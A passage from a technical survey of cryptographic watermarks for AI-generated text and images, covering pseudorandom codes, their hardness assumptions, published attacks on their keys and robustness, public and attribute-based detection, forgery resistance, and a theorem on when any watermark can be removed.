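1. For some constant η between 0 and 1/2, LPN(g, η) holds for every g that grows at least as fast as log² n.
2. For some constants η between 0 and 1/2 and ε between 0 and 1, LPN(n^ε, η) and XOR(2n^ε, t) both hold for every t of order log n.

Apart from z, a codeword has the form As ⊕ e, with G in place of A, so under LPN it looks random as long as G looks like a random matrix. Under the second option, G looks random by the planted XOR assumption. That assumption covers a single planted check and the code has many, but Christ and Gunn show that hiding n^ε checks reduces to hiding one in a matrix with n^ε extra columns.

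Under the first option, G has so few columns that it looks random without any assumption. Any t rows of a random matrix with g columns add up to zero with probability 2^−g. With n = 16,384 and t = 7, there are about 2^86 ways to choose the rows, so a matrix with 60 columns contains about 2^26 accidental checks, and the planted ones don't stand out. But an attacker can use an accidental check just as well as a planted one, so the code's pseudorandomness depends entirely on LPN being hard when the secret has only g ≈ log² n bits. An adversary running in time polynomial in n has time 2^O(√g), so this option needs LPN to be hard well beyond time polynomial in g.

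LPN has long been used in cryptography, but planted XOR is a much newer assumption. An earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper assumed it for a number of columns proportional to n. An anonymous CRYPTO 2024 reviewer pointed out that a known theorem makes the assumption false for that many columns. Christ and Gunn then reduced the number of columns, which avoids the attack and preserves all their results. With about log² n columns, planted XOR provably holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The code uses a number of columns between the range where the assumption is proved and the range where it is false.

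### Insertions and deletions

The discussion so far covers only flipped bits. If the student deletes one word near the start, every later bit shifts, and the decoder applies its checks to the wrong positions. Christ and Gunn describe a related trick in which the student asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. This defeats detectors that need runs of consecutive marked tokens. A provider can repair a hash-based scheme if the emojis come at regular intervals, but Christ and Gunn know of no repair if the model inserts them at random.

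Their own solution spreads each bit of a codeword over a block of T random bits whose majority equals that bit. A random block of 10,000 bits typically has about 100 more of one value than of the other. Random flips and deletions shrink this surplus but tend to leave the same value in the majority. The decoder cuts the damaged string into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. Because random deletions are spread about evenly through the string, the new blocks roughly line up with the old ones, and each recovered bit is right with a constant probability above one half. The parity checks then deal with the remaining errors.

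This covers random deletions at any constant rate below 1, together with random flips at any constant rate below one half. The code needs a lot of text, though, because T must be much larger than the number of blocks. For an inner codeword of 16,384 bits, the total must be well over 268 million bits (about 16 million tokens at 17 bits each). The theorem also requires varied text with few repeated words.

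*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) handles insertions, deletions and substitutions at positions the attacker chooses. Its code uses a large alphabet in which each symbol stands for a position in a binary codeword. The decoder relies mainly on which positions are represented in the text, so a deletion removes one symbol without displacing the others. The alphabet must grow polynomially with the length of the code, which causes the heavy entropy requirement that Mazor and colleagues later reduced.

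Golowich and Moitra assume, for their underlying binary code, a family of weak pseudorandom functions that are O(log n)-local, meaning each output depends on only about log n of the input bits. Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2025), in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, regard this assumption as weaker than Christ and Gunn's, but it yields only secret-key codes.

### Other constructions, and a limit on all of them

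Ghentiyala and Guruswami considered only bit-flip errors and looked for other assumptions on which to base the codes. Their first construction gives public-key codes from two conjectures. One is the planted hyperloop assumption, under which an efficient algorithm can barely tell whether a random collection of groups of five points hides a special structure of size about log n. The other is that a generator proposed by Oded Goldreich, which computes each output bit from five input bits as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄x₅, produces bits that look random. The resulting guarantee is weaker than Christ and Gunn's because the attacker's advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible. The usual ways of reducing that advantage would destroy the codes' tolerance for errors.

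The second construction relaxes planted XOR by letting the secret rows of G add up to a sparse random vector with noise rate ε, rather than exactly zero. This seems harder to detect, though Ghentiyala and Guruswami call their evidence for that minor. The relaxation also requires a lower noise rate η in the LPN assumption, because the product of ε and η can be at most of order log(m)/m, where m is the number of columns.

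They also built a secret-key code whose security against polynomial-time attackers with limited memory needs no unproved assumption. The attacker sees a stream of codewords of length O(n) and can store fewer than about n^1.5 bits. Generative models typically use more memory than that, so the result doesn't yet protect their output.

One-way functions, the minimal assumption in cryptography, are enough to build pseudorandom codes if the share of errors shrinks towards zero as codewords get longer. But *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) proves that almost no generic cryptographic tool can yield a code that corrects a constant rate of random errors if the reduction is black-box, meaning that it uses the tool only through its inputs and outputs. The result covers everything one can build from idealised hash functions, and even from an idealised form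 of program obfuscation, one of the strongest tools cryptographers consider. It explains why all these constructions rely on specific, structured problems such as LPN. A watermark that must survive a fixed percentage of random changes therefore needs either an assumption of that kind or a proof that uses the tool's internal details.

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, published in December 2025, tries to avoid the quasi-polynomial attack. It builds on a heuristic construction from Christ and Gunn, which shuffles the positions of an ordinary error-correcting code's codewords with a secret permutation and adds noise. The newer construction also permutes the alphabet separately at each position. Under the permuted codes conjecture, the result looks random for any linear code whose dual distance, the weight of the lightest parity check that all codewords satisfy, is at least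 some fixed power of n. In the sparse-check construction, the dual distance is of order log n, which makes the search for checks feasible. The paper argues that attacks may need close to exponential time when there are no light checks to find.

The conjecture follows from an earlier one about "permuted puzzles", but both are recent. Christ and Gunn had already noted that shuffling alone fails for some codes, including a classic family with sparse checks.

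### Attacks at practical sizes

None of these theorems gives the codeword length needed for a given level of security. Wang and colleagues worked this out for the sparse-check code. They chose generous sizes for text because Christ and Gunn had proposed no concrete ones, allowing up to 4,096 tokens of 32 bits each, for a maximum n of 2^17. They set g to log₂ of the number of possible checks and took that as the nominal security level in bits. All three of their attacks assume the attacker knows the public encoding key.

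The first two attacks break undetectability. One searches G for sets of t rows that add up to zero. It lists the sums of about t/2 rows from the top half of the matrix and from the bottom half, then looks for matches between the two lists, which avoids trying every set. At weight 4, for instance, it compares sums of two rows. A handful of recovered parity checks is enough to recognise marked content.

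The other attack exploits a shortcut in key generation. Christ and Gunn's overview gives a simplified procedure that starts with 0.01n random rows and makes every further row the sum of t − 1 of them. With n = 2^17, there are about 1,300 initial rows, which form about 860,000 pairs. At weight t = 3, each of the roughly 130,000 remaining rows is the sum of one such pair, so there must be many duplicates. Two identical rows of G force two bits of every codeword to agree, apart from noise. About one key in 15 has this defect at weight 5, and about one in 800,000 at weight 7, so at higher weights the attacker needs many keys to find a weak one.

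The third attack breaks watermark robustness. The attacker recovers the noise e that the encoder added, then flips only bits that e didn't flip. If e has a rate of 10 per cent, flipping 20 per cent of the bits at random gives 26 per cent errors, because some flips undo the noise, but the attacker's changes give 30 per cent. Christ and Gunn's theorem doesn't exclude this attack, because it applies only to changes that are independent of the keys.

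The table gives the cost of each attack on text as a power of two, so that 21 means 2^21 operations.

| Weight of checks | Nominal security | Finding secret checks | Finding a weak key | Removing the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| 5 | 78 | 37 | 27 | 74 |
| 7 | 107 | 52 | 43 | 74 |
| 10 | 148 | 73 | 66 | 74 |
| 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |

An ordinary computer performs 2^21 operations in a fraction of a second and 2^43 in hours. The removal attack takes about 2^73 operations and is the least alarming of the three, because it saves the attacker only a few percentage points of editing. A student could avoid the computation by editing more.

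The attacks that find checks or weak keys start from the encoding matrix, so they are serious for a public-key watermark, where many companies embed the mark and a regulator detects it. If a provider keeps the encoding key secret, attackers don't have that matrix. But they can still search for checks of weight 3 by brute force, using only codewords recovered from the output.

Wang and colleagues also tested the scheme in a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with responses of 1,024 tokens. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the legitimate detector couldn't find the watermark at all. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60 per cent of responses, but the text had begun to mix languages, and at 1.6 and above the text was almost unreadable. The code failed on text even without an attacker, because most bits of readable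 text are too predictable to carry the codeword.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran their attacks at a temperature of 1.8. The search for checks succeeded against every key at weights 3 and 4. The recovered checks identified 61 per cent of the marked samples at weight 3 and 98 per cent at weight 4, with no false alarms. The rate at weight 3 was probably low because the test required checks to hold 60 per cent of the time, and with about 20 per cent of the bits wrong, a genuine check held only 60.8 per cent of the time.

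The suggested repair for the weak keys is to draw the secret checks first and compute G from them. Christ and Gunn's formal definition already uses this order, so the attack applies to the simplified procedure, not to the code in their theorem. Key generation then takes on the order of n³ steps instead of n². At weight 3 the repair achieves little, because about nine pairs of independently drawn checks share two of their three positions, and each such pair again makes two rows of G identical.

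Heavier checks and longer codewords protect against the search for checks. Reaching 128 bits of security requires codewords of about 2^20 bits with checks of weight 15, or 2^32 bits with checks of weight 9. A model with an output limit of 32,768 tokens could supply at most 2^20 bits, at 32 bits per token. Against the removal attack, even codewords of 2^24 bits fall slightly short of 128-bit security.

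These limits come partly from the strict formal threshold. At the sizes in the table, the formal decoder requires 55.3 per cent of the checks to hold. A cut-off seven standard deviations above chance would be about 51 per cent, and at an error rate of 7.4 per cent it would allow weights up to about 24 instead of 14. A provider could use the extra weight for secrecy if it accepted a tiny but fixed false-alarm rate.

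### Watermarked images

Image models suit these codes better because they start from a large amount of pure randomness. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, starts with a latent, an array of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and gradually turns it into a picture. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2025) put a codeword into the signs of these numbers. If yᵢ is an ordinary random draw and xᵢ is the codeword bit, the marked latent has (1 − 2xᵢ)|yᵢ| at position i, which is positive for 0 and negative for 1. Since the codeword looks random, the latent looks like ordinary normal noise. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (October 2026), which deals with attackers who can query the detector, describes the same embedding method.

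To detect the mark, the provider runs the image model backwards to estimate the latent from the picture, then reads the latent's signs. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with codewords of 16,384 bits, the encoder's noise affected 1.8 per cent of the bits, and 7.4 per cent were wrong after generation and inversion. At that rate, checks of weight 3 hold about 81 per cent of the time and checks of weight 7 about 66 per cent, so the provider can easily detect the mark without any loss of picture quality.

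Gunn, Zhao and Song tested undetectability by training a neural network to spot marked images, and reported that the network failed. But their implementation mostly uses checks of weight 3, and an attacker who knows the structure of the code does far better than a general-purpose network. With the public key, Wang and colleagues recovered secret checks for every key at weight 3 and used them to recognise 93 per cent of marked images, with no false alarms. At weight 4, they recovered checks for 79 per cent of keys and then recognised 66 per cent of marked images, with 4 per cent false alarms. Every key was weak at weight 3, compared with 2.3 per cent of keys at weight 4. Even at weight 7, which Gunn, Zhao and Song recommend for cryptographic undetectability, finding checks takes fewer than 2^46 operations.

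Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the mark from 100 images with weight-3 checks by searching for a small change to the pixels that would reverse the signs of the latent. They succeeded for 67 per cent of the images when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8, for 89 per cent when the limit was 12, and for 96 per cent when it was 16. The cryptanalysis may have contributed little to these results, because someone without any key who inverts the model reads about 93 per cent of the signs correctly and could aim at almost the same target.

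Wang and colleagues recommend that image schemes add more noise to the codeword and use heavier checks. Heavier checks would prevent the current implementation from recovering the 512-bit message it stores in each image, because its decoding method works only when the checks are light. Christ and Gunn's general method for longer messages does not need that decoding method. It writes the message bit by bit, with a zero-bit codeword for each 1 and a random string for each 0. A 512-bit message would then need 513 blocks, the last of which marks the presence of a message, and a latent of 16,384 numbers would leave fewer than 32 bits for each block.

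## Attackers who can query the detector, and forged watermarks

Christ and Gunn's theorem covers changes that an attacker chooses without learning anything about the key. But a student with an account on the service can collect thousands of watermarked essays before she edits one, and if her university offers a detector, she can resubmit drafts until it fails to flag one.

### Why a fixed noise channel is too weak a test

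The error-correction condition for pseudorandom codes fixes the channel before the keys are drawn. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) call this oblivious robustness in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*. To show how weak this guarantee can be, they use an example from Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*. The example modifies a model with a robust watermark so that it omits the watermark whenever the prompt is itself marked text. An attacker who has never seen marked text can't exploit this, so the modified model is exactly as robust as the original under the oblivious definition. But any user can get an unmarked reply with two queries and no editing, by requesting a response and sending it back as a prompt.

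The example is contrived, but a detector can also leak its key in a more ordinary way. Christ and Gunn's decoder reports a watermark when enough of its secret parity checks hold. An attacker can damage a marked string until it barely passes, then flip one more bit and query again. If the answer changes to no, more of the checks involving that bit held than failed before the flip. Each answer reveals a little about the secret checks. An attacker who knew all of them could defeat the decoder by solving a set of linear equations and changing a vanishingly small share of the bits.

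### The adaptive robustness game

Alrabiah and colleagues define a stronger property, adaptive robustness, through a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the key.

1. The challenger draws a secret key and opens an empty record.
2. The attacker requests codewords for messages of her choice. She can make as many requests as she has time for and can base each one on earlier replies. The challenger records every message m with its codeword c.
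3. The attacker submits a string x.
4. The challenger decodes x and gets m′, which may be ⊥.
5. The attacker wins if the record contains a pair (m, c) such that x differs from c in at most δn of its n bits and m′ ≠ m.

The code is adaptively δ-robust if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. This game has no decoding queries. To model a detector, the second step must also let the attacker send any string and see the decoder's output. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines the robustness of secret-key text watermarks with both kinds of query, followed by a final submission.

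In the public-key version, the attacker receives the encoding key and makes her own codewords. She must submit the message and random choices used to generate a codeword, along with a slightly altered copy of the codeword that decodes wrongly. Her task would be too easy if she only had to submit two similar strings that decode differently, because every decoder has a threshold and she could pick strings on either side of it.

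Cohen and colleagues conjectured that Christ and Gunn's code was adaptively robust, and Alrabiah and colleagues proved it for a version whose encoder flips a fixed number of bits. The attacker may know the encoding matrix but not the secret checks. In the earlier example with 60 columns, about 67 million checks of weight 7 fit the matrix, and the decoder's list looks to the attacker like a random selection from them. To make the decoder fail, she would need errors that break about half of all these checks. The proof shows that no sufficiently small set of errors does this, wherever she places them, because the share of checks that hold is nearly the same as if the errors had fallen at random.

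This part of the proof needs no hardness assumption, although the code still needs one to look random. This part also accounts for the removal attack by Wang and colleagues, because the theorem adds the encoder's noise rate to the rate of the attacker's edits.

A code that only signals "marked" can tolerate changes to any constant fraction of its bits below one half. This is the best possible limit, because flipping half the bits at random erases all the information. If the code carries a one-bit message, the limit falls to one quarter. An attacker can take a codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1, which agree in about half their positions, and build a string that differs from each in only about a quarter. The decoder can't return both messages, so it must be wrong for one of them. All these results cover only substitutions, which suits images with fixed-length latents but not text from which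 someone deletes a word.

### Making the detector's answers worthless

To define security against attackers who can query the detector, Alrabiah and colleagues compare the real code with an ideal one that has no key. In the ideal version, the challenger answers each encoding request with a fresh random string and records it. When the attacker asks to decode a string, the challenger looks for a recorded string within δn bits of it and returns that string's message, or ⊥ if no recorded string is that close. At the end, the attacker guesses which version she has been querying, rather than submitting a forgery or a damaged codeword. The real code is called ideal if no efficient attacker can tell the two versions apart.

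This requirement includes pseudorandomness, soundness and adaptive robustness. It also prevents an attacker from learning about the key by querying the detector, because she could work out every answer herself by comparing her string with the ones she has received.

An ordinary pseudorandom code fails the test partly because it is too robust. Its decoder accepts some strings beyond the limit of δn changes, and which ones it accepts depends on the key. The conversion to an ideal code gives the decoder an exact cut-off:

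1. The encoder draws a random seed r and applies a secret pseudorandom function to r and the message m. This gives two strings, R₁ and R₂.
2. It encodes r, m and R₂ together, using R₁ in place of its usual random choices.
3. The decoder recovers r, m and R₂, recomputes the function and rejects the string if R₂ is wrong.
4. It then encodes everything again with R₁, which reproduces the original codeword exactly, and accepts only if the submitted string differs from that codeword in at most δn bits.

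The third step stops an attacker from inventing a message the encoder never issued, and the fourth removes the blurred edge. Using a pseudorandom function requires no extra assumption, because the existence of any pseudorandom code already implies that pseudorandom functions exist.

The conversion needs a code that can carry the seed and the tag R₂ as well as the message. Alrabiah and colleagues build one by giving each bit of a random key its own one-bit codeword, masking the error-corrected message with a pseudorandom string made from that key, and secretly shuffling all the positions. The share of changes the code tolerates drops from almost one half to almost one quarter, even if the provider only wants to mark the output and not embed a message. The encoding is also longer. With a 128-bit key and 16,384 bits per codeword, the key alone takes up about 2.1 million bits, or 123,000 tokens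 at 17 bits each.

An attacker who has both the public encoding key and a detector can make codewords that the challenger never recorded, so there is no obvious ideal world to compare with. For this case, Alrabiah and colleagues prove a related property called CCA security. They treat a hash function as a random oracle, a truly random function that everyone can query. Their construction tolerates changes to up to 1/32 of the bits.

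Even an ideal code doesn't stop the student from repeatedly rewriting her essay and checking it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The code guarantees that she has to change more than the stated share to succeed.

### Why robust undetectable watermarks need these codes

Alrabiah and colleagues also argue that any robust, undetectable text watermark gives a pseudorandom code. Suppose a user asks a language model for a long random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange", and the unmarked model chooses each word by a fair coin flip. If the watermark is undetectable, the marked sequences must also look like fair coin flips to anyone without the key. If it is robust to some channel, the detector still recognises a marked sequence after the channel has altered it. If it is sound, the detector rejects unrelated sequences. These are the three conditions for a pseudorandom code with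 a single message, where the model with this fixed prompt is the encoder and the detector is the decoder.

The limits on the codes therefore apply to the watermarks. In particular, the impossibility result by Garg and colleagues rules out most generic ways to build an undetectable watermark that survives a constant rate of random errors. A provider can avoid this limit by giving up either undetectability, as the green list does, or tolerance of scattered edits, as the seeded scheme does.

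### Detection with a public key

With a secret-key detector, everyone has to rely on whoever holds the key. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two cases where this is awkward. A patient who wants to know whether a model wrote her medical summary may not want to send it to the model's provider. A court that has to decide whether a provider's model wrote something harmful can't reasonably leave the test to that provider. Publishing the secret key would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone add the watermark to any text. *DHMark* (2026) therefore separates public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where a positive result also shows that an authorised issuer generated the text.

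Fairoze and colleagues use a digital signature, which takes a secret key to produce and a public key to check. Without the secret key, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature on a new message. Their scheme hides the signature in the text that follows the signed passage:

1. The model writes ℓ tokens in the ordinary way. These are the message.
2. The provider hashes the message, signs the hash and encodes the signature with an error-correcting code. It then masks the result with a second hash of the message, so that the bits look random.
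3. The model embeds one bit in each of the next blocks of ℓ tokens. It generates a candidate block, hashes it and tries again until the hash equals the required bit, which takes two attempts on average.

The detector tries every starting point, recomputes the hashes to read the bits, removes the mask and checks the signature with the public key. If a block is too predictable to give the right hash, as when "Tyrannosaurus" can only be followed by "Rex", the model writes the wrong bit and relies on the error-correcting code to fix it.

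The proof treats the hash functions as random oracles and assumes that every block has plenty of randomness. In Cohen and colleagues' restatement, no block may have a probability above 2^−λ. With λ = 128 and one bit of entropy per token, the block length ℓ would have to be about 128 tokens. If the encoded signature has 384 bits, the message and signature together take 49,280 tokens. The robustness theorem requires an untouched passage twice that long, roughly the length of a novel. An implementation can use shorter blocks or put several bits in each, but this weakens the guarantee or requires more attempts.

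The scheme loses almost all tolerance of scattered edits. Changing one word of the message changes its hash, so the signature no longer verifies. Changing a word early in the signature part is nearly as damaging, because the hash of each block depends on all the signature blocks before it. As with any public detector, anyone who has the key can also tell watermarked outputs from unwatermarked ones.

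Its protection against forgery is weaker than Fairoze and colleagues suggest. Their theorem requires only that a forgery share one run of ℓ tokens with a genuine text, although they write that it has to consist overwhelmingly of genuine tokens. A forger can get close to that minimum by keeping the 128 tokens of a genuine message and reading the hidden bits from the text that followed. She then writes her own continuation, rewording each block until its hash gives the same bit. The signature is still valid, although she has written 49,152 of the 49,280 tokens.

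The code with secret parity checks can't support public detection just by publishing the checks, because anyone who had them could remove the watermark. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) says that the codes in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* may keep a watermark effective even against attackers who have a public detection key.

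### Hostile edits and forged text

Suppose a model writes two pages of medical advice that include the sentence "Never take these two drugs together", and somebody changes "Never" to "Always". Any watermark that survives the replacement of one word in ten will survive this edit, and the detector will attribute the dangerous version to the provider. Every scheme that is robust in this sense has the same problem, because text with few enough changed words must still count as marked, regardless of how the changes affect its meaning.

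The usual soundness condition doesn't help, because it covers only text produced independently of the key. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, consider that too narrow now that most writers have had some contact with marked models. They start with an imaginary ledger of every prompt and response, and an explicit rule for which strings count as the provider's. A watermark is faithful if no efficient attacker who can query both the model and the detector can find a string on which the detector and the rule disagree. Such a disagreement is a failure of robustness if the detector misses a string that the rule attributes to the provider, and a failure of soundness if it flags one that the rule doesn't.

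Lin and colleagues turn this into a definition that makes robustness and unforgeability compatible. An ordinary digital signature treats every altered message as a forgery, which would rule out robustness altogether. They count a text as a forgery only if it is far from everything the attacker received. Except with negligible probability, the detector must satisfy

Ver(ζ) = 1 if and only if ζ is close to some response y that the attacker received,

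for every text ζ that an efficient attacker can produce. The "if" is robustness and the "only if" is unforgeability. "Close" can be any yes-or-no rule that the designer picks.

An ideal pseudorandom code satisfies this when the model's output is uniformly random, but ordinary text introduces errors. In the earlier example with p = 0.3, 20 per cent of the bits in the marked text disagree with the codeword. A decoder that accepts up to 24 per cent errors could reject a text in which the attacker changed only 5 per cent of the bits. It could also accept a string that differs from the marked text in up to 44 per cent of its bits, if those differences correct all the existing errors.

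Lin and colleagues avoid this by checking closeness to the text itself. They use a property-preserving hash, which compresses a block of text but still lets anyone compare two hashes to tell whether the blocks were close. The provider hashes each block, signs the hash and hides both in the next block. The detector extracts each signature, checks that it is valid and tests whether the preceding block is close to the one the provider signed. A forger would have to produce a new signature or find a distant block whose hash passes as close, and the proof rules out both.

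The hash can also recover the original block from the altered one, which helps with the drug warning. The detector still flags the altered advice, but a verifier can see that the model wrote "Never" and someone else changed it to "Always". Lin and colleagues offer recovery because they doubt that any single rule of closeness can match everyone's judgement about who is responsible for a text.

Their construction measures closeness by counting changed bits within aligned blocks, so deleting a single word can misalign the rest of a block. The secret-key version tolerates substitutions in a constant fraction of the text, while the public-key version, which hides the signatures using Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, tolerates only a fraction that shrinks as the text grows. The last block of a chain has no signature after it, so the proof does not limit how much that block can differ from the original,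 which leaves a tenth of the text unprotected in a chain of ten blocks.

For images, even defining closeness is difficult. Lin and colleagues describe another paper by Fairoze and others, which tested neural networks that compress pictures into embeddings that should be close together for similar pictures. It was easy to find pictures that looked different but had close embeddings, which a forger could exploit. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), that work shows that a watermark can be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable in principle, but not in practice until the embedding becomes more robust. A property-preserving hash for pixel values would avoid the problem, though Lin and colleagues think the known ones may be too inefficient to use.

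### Deciding who may detect what

A provider may want to share its detector with some people without making it public. Huang and colleagues give the example of a conference that lets its area chairs check submissions for machine-written text. If authors had the detector, they could edit their papers until the papers passed. But if each chair gets a full key, they can also test papers in other areas, or scan a colleague's public posts to learn what she uses a model for.

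In attribute-based watermarking, each detection key works only on certain topics. The method uses a constrained pseudorandom function, which has a master key that computes the function on every input and limited keys that compute it only on inputs satisfying some condition. The function's values on all other inputs look random to the holder of a limited key.

The model first writes a draft, and a classifier labels its topic. The provider applies the function to the label and derives the key of a pseudorandom code from the result. It then generates the final response with a codeword from that code. A chair's detector labels the paper, computes the function with the chair's limited key and runs the decoder. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, the provider stores one master key instead of 2^50 separate keys, one for each combination.

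Huang and colleagues prove that a limited key produces the same detection results as the master key within its scope. Outside that scope, the key's holder can't distinguish marked text from unmarked text, and she can't remove the mark by changing a small share of the text, even after seeing many marked outputs. She also can't write text that the master detector wrongly flags, but that guarantee assumes she has never queried the model, so it doesn't cover a forger who studies marked outputs. None of these guarantees limits what the holder can do within her key's scope.

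The watermark's robustness here depends on the classifier's adversarial robustness. If a small edit makes the classifier label a medical text as economics, the detector derives the wrong code key and fails to detect the watermark. The proof assumes that an efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of changing the label with a small edit. It also assumes that the draft and the final response nearly always get the same label. The prototype used an off-the-shelf relevance model, which has no such guarantee.

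Huang and colleagues tested the prototype on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with five topics. The right key detected 86 to 98 per cent of the outputs, but keys for other topics also flagged 14 to 33 per cent. The researchers attribute the wrong-key detections mainly to false alarms in their implementation of the code. These false alarms also leave the prototype far from reliable enough for a conference to use it to accuse an author.

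The table lists what each kind of attacker can see and the guarantees proved against that attacker. LPN here means the assumption that the problem stays hard even for attackers with subexponential running time.

| Scheme | Attacker's access | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pseudorandom code | None before choosing the changes | Mark survives any constant share of flipped bits below 1/2 | LPN, or the alternative pair with planted XOR, for undetectability |
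| Same code, adaptive analysis | Many codewords, or the encoding key | Same limit for a mark; below 1/4 for a one-bit message | None for robustness; LPN for undetectability |
| Ideal code | Codewords and the decoder's answers | Exact cut-off at any constant share below 1/4; answers reveal nothing about the key | LPN |
| CCA-secure code | Encoding key and the decoder's answers | Mark survives a small constant share, at most 1/32 | LPN; random oracle |
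| Signature hidden in text | Marked texts and the public detection key | Mark survives in a long untouched passage; flagged text shares at least ℓ consecutive tokens with a genuine one | Secure signatures; random oracles; enough entropy in every block |
| Chained robust signatures, secret key | Marked texts and the detector's answers | Text close to a response in every block is flagged; flagged text is close in every block but the last | Secure signatures; collision-resistant hashing; LPN; high-entropy text |
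| Chained robust signatures, public key | Marked texts and the public detection key | As above, with a share of changes that shrinks as the text grows | Secure signatures; collision-resistant hashing; random oracles; high-entropy text |
| Attribute-based watermark | Marked outputs and a detection key for other topics | Mark stays undetectable and survives a small constant share of changes | Constrained pseudorandom function; adaptively robust pseudorandom code; high-entropy outputs; consistent and adversarially robust classifier |

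## When any output watermark can be removed

Every guarantee so far holds only if the attacker limits how much she changes the output. The student has little reason to stay within that limit, because she only needs an essay that gets the same grade and that the detector doesn't flag.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark weak if it only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits, and strong if no efficient adversary can remove it without a marked loss of quality. A crude example of a weak watermark is a sentence at the end of every response stating that an AI model wrote it, which survives copying and pasting but is easy to delete. Pseudorandom codes are far better, but their guarantees are still weak in this sense. The paper proves that a strong watermark is impossible when four conditions hold, even if the key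 stays secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses.

### Equal quality, not equal meaning

The theorem needs a measure of quality. A function Q gives every response y to a prompt x a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1, whoever wrote the response. An attacker receives a marked response y and returns a new one, y′. She breaks the scheme with probability ε if, for every model and every prompt,

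Pr[Detectₖ(x, y′) = false and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ ε.

The new response doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. Someone who wants a fake newspaper report of an invented event needs it to be convincing, but doesn't care whether the witness is a baker or a nurse.

The theorem would also be false if the attacker had to preserve the output's meaning. Suppose a prompt asks for a long story and leaves open the names of forty people and places. For each name, the model has two equally good options and uses the secret key to pick one. The detector flags a story only if all forty names match the key, which happens with probability 2^−40 for a story written without the key. An attacker who has to keep the names can rewrite every sentence without removing this watermark. A prompt that specifies the names would also prevent the attacker from changing them, but then the model couldn't use them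 to carry a watermark.

Some later work on defences gives the attacker this harder task. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) counts a removal as successful only if the attacker also preserves the marked text's content. The closeness rule of Lin and colleagues has a similar effect. Both tests make sense if the attacker wants one particular text, such as a leaked report that has to stay accurate. They don't measure protection against the student, who can use any good essay.

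### The four conditions

1. The detector raises few false alarms. This is the usual soundness condition, with an explicit number ε_pos in place of a negligible probability.
2. The attacker has a quality oracle, which computes Q(x, y) for any response she submits.
3. The attacker has a perturbation oracle P, which makes a small random change to a response. For every prompt and response, the result is at least as good as before with probability at least ε_pert. P can't depend on the key. If the marked model itself made the changes, for example, it might put the mark back.
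4. Repeated changes by P lead quickly from any good response to a random good response.

To state the last condition exactly, Zhang and colleagues use a graph whose points are the responses with quality at least q. An arrow runs from one response to another if P can turn the first into the second. An attacker who repeatedly applies P and rejects every result with quality below q takes a random walk on this graph.

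The graph must be irreducible, meaning the walk can get from any good response to any other without passing through a response below the quality threshold. It must also be aperiodic, which rules out walks that return to a point only at regular intervals. A walk with both properties settles into a single stationary distribution π, wherever it starts. The mixing time T is the number of steps needed for the distribution of the walk's position to come within a small distance ε_dist of π from any starting point. The theorem holds even if T is very large, but the attack would then take too long to be useful, so the attacker also needs the walk to mix quickly.

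Suppose the fourth condition holds for every bar at or above the v-th percentile of quality among marked responses, and let T be the longest mixing time among those bars. According to the theorem, an attacker who queries P t times succeeds with probability at least

(1 − v/100)(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist) · Pr[at least T of the t changes pass the quality check].

With v = 50, a false-alarm rate of one in ten and ε_pert = 1/2, the attacker succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, using a number of queries proportional to T. Her success rate is roughly halved because the condition covers only bars from the median upwards, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the worse half of marked responses. If the condition also holds for lower bars, down to v = 5, and the false-alarm rate is one in a thousand, her success rate is about 95 per cent.

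Zhang and colleagues argue that the conditions usually hold wherever a watermark is possible. They contend that checking a response is generally no harder than writing one. The perturbation oracle P may not exist for a prompt with a single correct answer, but that answer can't be watermarked either. When there are many good answers, P has to preserve quality only some of the time, while a watermark has to preserve it nearly always.

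### The proof, in an essay with twenty choices

Suppose an essay has twenty places where either of two words would be equally good. There are then 2^20, or about a million, equally good versions of the essay. The key determines one of the two words at each place, and the marked model always uses that word. The detector flags any version that has at least 17 of the 20 words set by the key. A version written without the key has about a 0.13 per cent chance of being flagged.

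The attacker doesn't know which words the key picked. Half the time, her procedure P goes to a random position and chooses at random between the two good words. The other half, it proposes a clumsy word, which the quality oracle rejects, so ε_pert is 1/2.

The proof has to show that the attacker gets enough accepted changes. From 500 proposals she gets 250 on average, and the probability that she gets fewer than 200 is a few in a million.

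The proof then shows that the final essay hardly depends on the one she started with. Once the walk has visited a place, a coin flip has decided the word there. After 200 accepted changes, the chance that the walk has missed any of the twenty places is below one in a thousand. If it has missed none, all million essays are equally likely. (If P always swapped the word instead of flipping a coin, the essay would differ from the original in an even number of places after every even number of steps. The walk would never settle, which is why the graph has to be aperiodic.)

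For other graphs, a standard bound gives a mixing time of at most a constant times

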